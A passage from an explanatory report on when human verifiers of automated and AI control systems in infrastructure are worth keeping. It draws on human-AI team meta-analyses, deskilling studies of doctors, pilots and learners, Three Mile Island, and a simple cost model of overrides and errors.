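In the bird task, errors fell from 27% to 10%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. In the hotel task, people must have overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers (4 of every 73), and more if they also corrected some of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

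Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Some of the data may be wrong, but the close match with the earlier analysis makes a large error unlikely.

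A loss is not inevitable. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its most recent studies, from 2022 and 2023. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 2024 analysis's data and found tentative evidence of better results where people learned afterwards whether they had been right. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when people got this feedback and with losses when they didn't. Operators often don't get this feedback. For example, an operator who lowers the AI's coagulant dose sees how the water turns out, but not how it would have turned out with the AI's dose.

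The sizes of these effects don't carry over to a control room. The AI in the bird task was wrong about a quarter of the time, which gave people plenty of errors to catch, whereas an automated controller in a waterworks may be wrong once in thousands of decisions. Most experiments also measure average performance, while a utility cares most about a few very damaging mistakes. But the value of a verifier probably still depends on relative skill. Verifiers help if they are more accurate than the machine in some cases and can tell which ones. As AI improves and operators practise less, more control rooms will resemble the hotel task.

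### Colonoscopists before and after AI

A verifier who is better than the machine today may lose that skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a decline in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

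The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

Outside experts were cautious about blaming the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the extra work, which arose because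 Poland had suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists.

Detection with AI switched on was also lower than expected, which suggests that something else had changed. A randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about 20%, which would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual figure with AI was 25.3%. Either the workload or the mix of patients had lowered detection on all days, or the doctors were searching less carefully even with the AI on.

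A Norwegian trial had a better design for detecting lost skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
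| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that the inexperienced doctors performed no better or worse after using the AI than before. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly either. The trial was large enough to suggest that a fall as big as the Polish one is unlikely, but too small to rule out a smaller one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

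The medical evidence for deskilling is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence in only one study, from Poland. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal.

But the Norwegian result is only mildly reassuring for a waterworks. A doctor who uses this software still steers the camera and looks at every stretch of bowel, and so keeps practising, whereas an operator whose AI sets every dose stops choosing doses. The Polish doctors had the AI on some days and not on others, which is closer to what happens when automation fails during an ordinary shift. Even if they had merely got used to relying on the software, patients examined without it still had a worse chance of a correct result.

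### Airline pilots: steady hands, weaker diagnosis

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged about 17,800 flying hours, in a full simulator. The researchers varied the amount of automation and graded the pilots' errors.

The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They remembered how to work the old navigation equipment, but did much worse at keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing with no significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

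Casner and colleagues then secretly switched off the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults, one at a time. The pilots remarked on 47 of the 48 faults they met. But 12 of the 16 pilots followed a wrong altimeter away from their assigned height, although another altimeter in the cockpit was correct. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times.

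About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand while a computer showed them which way to steer, and to 7% when they flew by hand without that guidance. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. This fits Bainbridge's pessimism about monitoring, though a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence that wandering thoughts caused the errors.

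*Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study, had less encouraging results on manual skill. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precise approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible, since a long-haul pilot can be less precise than a short-haul pilot and still fly within safe limits.

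Of these experiments, the pilot studies apply best to control rooms because they tested professionals at their own job, with automation that seldom fails. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 were in much the same position as Casner's pilots. Both had lost their warnings but had correct information available elsewhere. But the Casner study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the weaknesses. Pilots are also regularly trained and tested, which makes them a more favourable case than most operators.

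### Learning a task with AI help

Newcomers have no old skill to fall back on. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant, and all then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill people need most when they check a machine's work. The group without AI had met more errors and had to fix them.

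Scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. Seven who asked it only conceptual questions scored 65% on average, while four who had it write all the code scored 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the developers chose their own approach, the better scorers may have been more interested in learning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 10 to 15 minutes. In one experiment, people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI that had the answers, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, and the others 74%. This gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly at the start, and the AI had helped some weak participants avoid exclusion. In a second experiment, the researchers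 fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

The effect also appeared when Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these pupils' practice results rose by 48%, but they scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than pupils who had never had access. A version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm.

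Other results are milder. In an experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game better with AI help but had no reliable advantage or disadvantage afterwards. In another experiment, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who put more effort into solving logic puzzles themselves improved more, but how often they asked the AI for help made no clear difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an overview, includes a study that found no later loss of skill. The overview concludes that experiments like these do not establish a lasting loss.

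None of these experiments lasted as long as an operator's training, and a chatbot that answers questions differs from software that runs pumps. The experiments are still relevant to new operators, because an assistant that gives answers removes the effort through which people learn the task. Software that acts without being asked would presumably remove even more of that effort.

This weakens one of the arguments for keeping verifiers, that the post trains the next generation of experts. A newcomer who approves a machine's decisions all day gets little practice in making them. But checking is good practice if the newcomer decides before seeing the machine's answer, as K-water's operators could with their jar tests, and later finds out what happened.

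Losing a skill matters when the AI tool that replaces it is weak or missing. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) concedes that routine skill loss looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable. But infrastructure owners plan for AI failures, so they can't assume that their staff will never need the skill.

### A second opinion and a second source of information

The simplest argument for a human verifier is that people and machines make different mistakes. If a machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a person independently catches half of its errors, one error in 2,000 decisions gets through. A second copy of the same software would not achieve this, as NATS discovered when its backup failed on the same flight plan as the main system.

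The objection is that human verifiers are often less independent of the machine than they seem. An operator who reads the same faulty sensor as the machine will probably agree with it. Suppose half of the machine's errors come from bad readings that the operator also relies on. If the operator misses all of those and catches half of the rest, the detection rate is only 25%. Owners can restore some independence by giving the verifier separate information, such as a hand-taken water sample or a phone line to a neighbouring control room. In Ohio, the people who noticed that something was wrong were not looking at FirstEnergy's screens.

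Supporters also argue that people can cope with situations that no programmer foresaw. The Dutch Ramspol barrier is good evidence for this, because conditions there regularly required a different action from the one the software took. But people don't automatically do better in unusual conditions. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and others in which human-AI teams did no better than the AI alone on three difficult tasks, when the cases were unlike the AI's training data. The pilots in Casner's study noticed unusual readings but often failed to work out what to do. People are most likely to help in an unforeseen situation if they understand the process well and have a few minutes to think.

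### Errors too rare to notice, and correct decisions overruled

The more reliable a machine becomes, the harder it is to check. A verifier who reviews 100 decisions a shift and works 180 shifts a year sees 18,000 decisions. If the machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, the verifier sees fewer than two errors a year on average and is very unlikely to stay alert for them.

Planted errors can give the verifier practice as well as test them, provided the owner removes the errors before they reach the equipment. Planting two a month would raise the number of errors the verifier encounters from about 2 to about 26 a year. Staff may come to assume that every strange reading is a drill, so the plant should require the same response to all of them.

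Verifiers can also do harm by overruling a correct decision. At Three Mile Island, the emergency cooling started automatically and the operators cut it back. One remedy is to make overrides easier in the safe direction. Operators could freely add cooling or stop a train, but would need a second reading or a colleague's agreement before turning off a safety system. The extra check takes time, and the remedy works only if designers know in advance which direction is safe. Shedding load might have made the Iberian blackout worse, although it would have helped in Ohio.

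### Responsibility without control

Many people want a human verifier so that someone is answerable for what a machine does. Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that this can put the blame on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with little control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

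Elish uses Three Mile Island as an example. Two days before the accident, staff had left valves closed after a routine test, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had known about trouble with clogged filters for weeks and kept the reactor running. Yet within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the organisation, but concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

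The operators made a serious mistake, and Elish does not deny it. She argues that designers, managers and regulators had at least as much control over what happened, and that their decisions got less attention. A driver watching a self-driving car is in a similar position. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges.

This objection is about how people assign blame, so it doesn't show that verifiers are useless. An owner can address much of it by matching responsibility to control. A verifier should be held responsible for a decision only if they had the information, time and authority to change it. The owner should record in advance who is responsible for the rest, including alarms, staffing and test procedures. Protecting verifiers from punishment, as the investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended for operators who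 shed load, also makes them more likely to act.

### When oversight becomes a reason to buy

Green (2022) argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make matters worse. The requirement creates "a false sense of security", because an agency can justify a poor system by pointing to the person who is supposed to catch its errors. The supplier and the agency can then avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

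Green proposes two steps before a government agency uses an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The first step suits infrastructure well. NuScale did something like it when it tested its three-person crew in a simulator before the American nuclear regulator approved the plan. The Maeslant barrier would be harder, because its legal reliability depends partly on human success rates taken from a general handbook. Seeking public approval for every control system in a waterworks is less practical, and disclosing some of the details would help an attacker. A technically competent regulator could instead review the evidence and publish a summary.

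One could reply to Green that a flawed system with a flawed verifier may still be better than what it replaces, so waiting for evidence could mean keeping something worse. This is a serious objection for a small town that can't find an operator. It supports running a limited trial and measuring the results, but it doesn't justify assuming that the oversight works.

### What a verifier is worth: a simple model

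A simple calculation shows how these arguments interact. A verifier pays for themselves, per decision, when

p·d·E > (1 − p)·f·F + wages

Here p is the chance that the machine's decision is wrong, and d is the share of those errors the verifier catches and corrects. E is the cost of an error that gets through. f is the share of correct decisions that the verifier wrongly overrides, and F is the cost of each such override. All the numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a real plant.

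Suppose d is 0.5, f is 0.002, E is 1,000 and F is 50, in any unit of money. If the machine is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, the verifier prevents losses of 0.001 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 0.5 per decision and causes losses of 0.999 × 0.002 × 50 ≈ 0.1, so the balance before wages is about +0.4. If the machine is wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, the benefit falls to 0.05 while the harm stays at about 0.1. The balance is then about −0.05, so the verifier does more harm than good even if unpaid. The verifier breaks even before wages at a machine error rate of about 1 in 5,000.

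| Change from the first case (p = 0.001) | Losses prevented | Losses caused | Balance before wages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| Machine ten times as reliable (p = 0.0001) | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| The same, but errors ten times as costly (E = 10,000) | 0.50 | 0.10 | +0.40 |
| Verifier catches only a tenth of errors (d = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Verifier overrides as often as in the hotel task (f = 0.055) | 0.50 | 2.75 | −2.25 |
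| A wrongful override is as bad as a missed error (F = 1,000) | 0.50 | 2.00 | −1.50 |

The false-override rate has a large effect because almost all of the machine's decisions are correct, so the verifier has many more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. An owner with a reliable machine may therefore gain more by preventing needless overrides than by making the verifier more vigilant. The last row resembles Three Mile Island, where the override caused the damage.

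Wages can also decide whether a verifier is worth keeping. If one unit is worth 10 euros, a balance of +0.4 is worth 4 euros per decision, or 400 euros over a shift with 100 decisions. A verifier who costs 420 euros per shift would then cost 20 euros more than the benefit. With ten decisions per shift, the benefit would be only 40 euros. But if the operator has to be in the building anyway, the extra wage cost of checking is small.

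The owner rarely knows p. If it is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, the average balance is about +0.175, so this uncertainty favours keeping the verifier. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000, the owner needs about 15,000 decisions without an error. An AI that sets a dose every five minutes makes that many in 52 days. But consecutive doses are too alike to count as separate tests, and those 52 days probably won't include a rare flood.

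The model also uses a single average error rate, although the rate varies with conditions. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions overall, but three-quarters of its errors fall in the 5% of decisions made in unusual conditions. Its error rate in those conditions is 0.0015, and checking each of those decisions has a balance of about +0.65, compared with about −0.09 for each of the rest. The owner should then ask a person to check only the unusual decisions, provided the software can recognise them. This kind of division of labour did better in the 2026 analysis.

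The model leaves out several other things:

- It treats d as fixed, although practice raises it, boredom lowers it, and it is close to zero when there is no time to act.
- It counts a catastrophe as no worse than many small losses with the same total. A city would reasonably pay extra to avoid the catastrophe.
- It gives no value to accountability, or to the skills a verifier keeps for the day the machine stops.
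- It assumes that designers work just as carefully when they know someone will check the machine, which Green has reason to doubt.

The third omission matters most for systems that must keep running. A verifier with a balance of −0.05 may still be worth employing if they are also the person who would run the plant by hand.

### Cross-checks, standby teams and practice

Automatic cross-checks are usually the cheapest alternative to a verifier. Software can compare two sensors or refuse a dose above a fixed limit, and it works equally well at any hour. In the model, a cross-check that catches only 30% of errors and wrongly blocks one correct decision in 10,000 has a balance of about +0.025 when the machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions. It is therefore worthwhile where the human verifier was not, before counting the cost of building and maintaining it.

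A cross-check detects only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and it can fail together with the system it checks. At Three Mile Island, several safety systems failed at once. The check should therefore use separate sensors and, if possible, separate software. A cross-check also changes the verifier's job, because it removes the obvious errors and leaves fewer, harder ones.

Standby teams avoid most of the harm from wrongful overrides, since they do nothing while the machine appears to work. They suit failures that are obvious and leave time to respond, such as a stuck barrier gate or a stranded train. They are of little use when a wrong decision looks plausible and sets off no alarm, because nobody calls them. They also need skills they seldom use. Rough training estimates for the Maeslant barrier suggest that letting those skills decline would do far more harm than not improving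 them.

Periodic manual operation has the best experimental support as a way to keep those skills, because *Flying the Needles* found recent practice to be the stronger predictor. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) also links too little manual flying to several accidents and incidents. But the practice has to include the thinking, since Casner and colleagues concluded that steering by hand while a computer shows which way to steer is probably not enough to keep a pilot's instrument skills sharp. An operator who enters the dose an AI suggests is doing much the same thing.

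Manual practice on a live plant increases errors if the person is less accurate than the machine. Suppose the machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and a person once in 1,000. If the person takes over for one shift in 15, about once a month, the average rises from 1 to 1.6 errors per 10,000 decisions. The owner can limit this increase by having the machine check the person. If it catches half of the person's errors, the average is about 1.3. Washington's trains already have such a check, since the protection software can still apply the brakes when an operator drives by hand.

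Simulators let people practise without risk to the public and can show them faults that might never occur during a manual shift. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer simulators can maintain skills such as navigation and diagnosis. But the pilots whose airline training had included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the others. One explanation is that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures, so pilots learn only how to respond to those. A control room could avoid this by changing the faults every time and having someone other than the regular trainer choose them.
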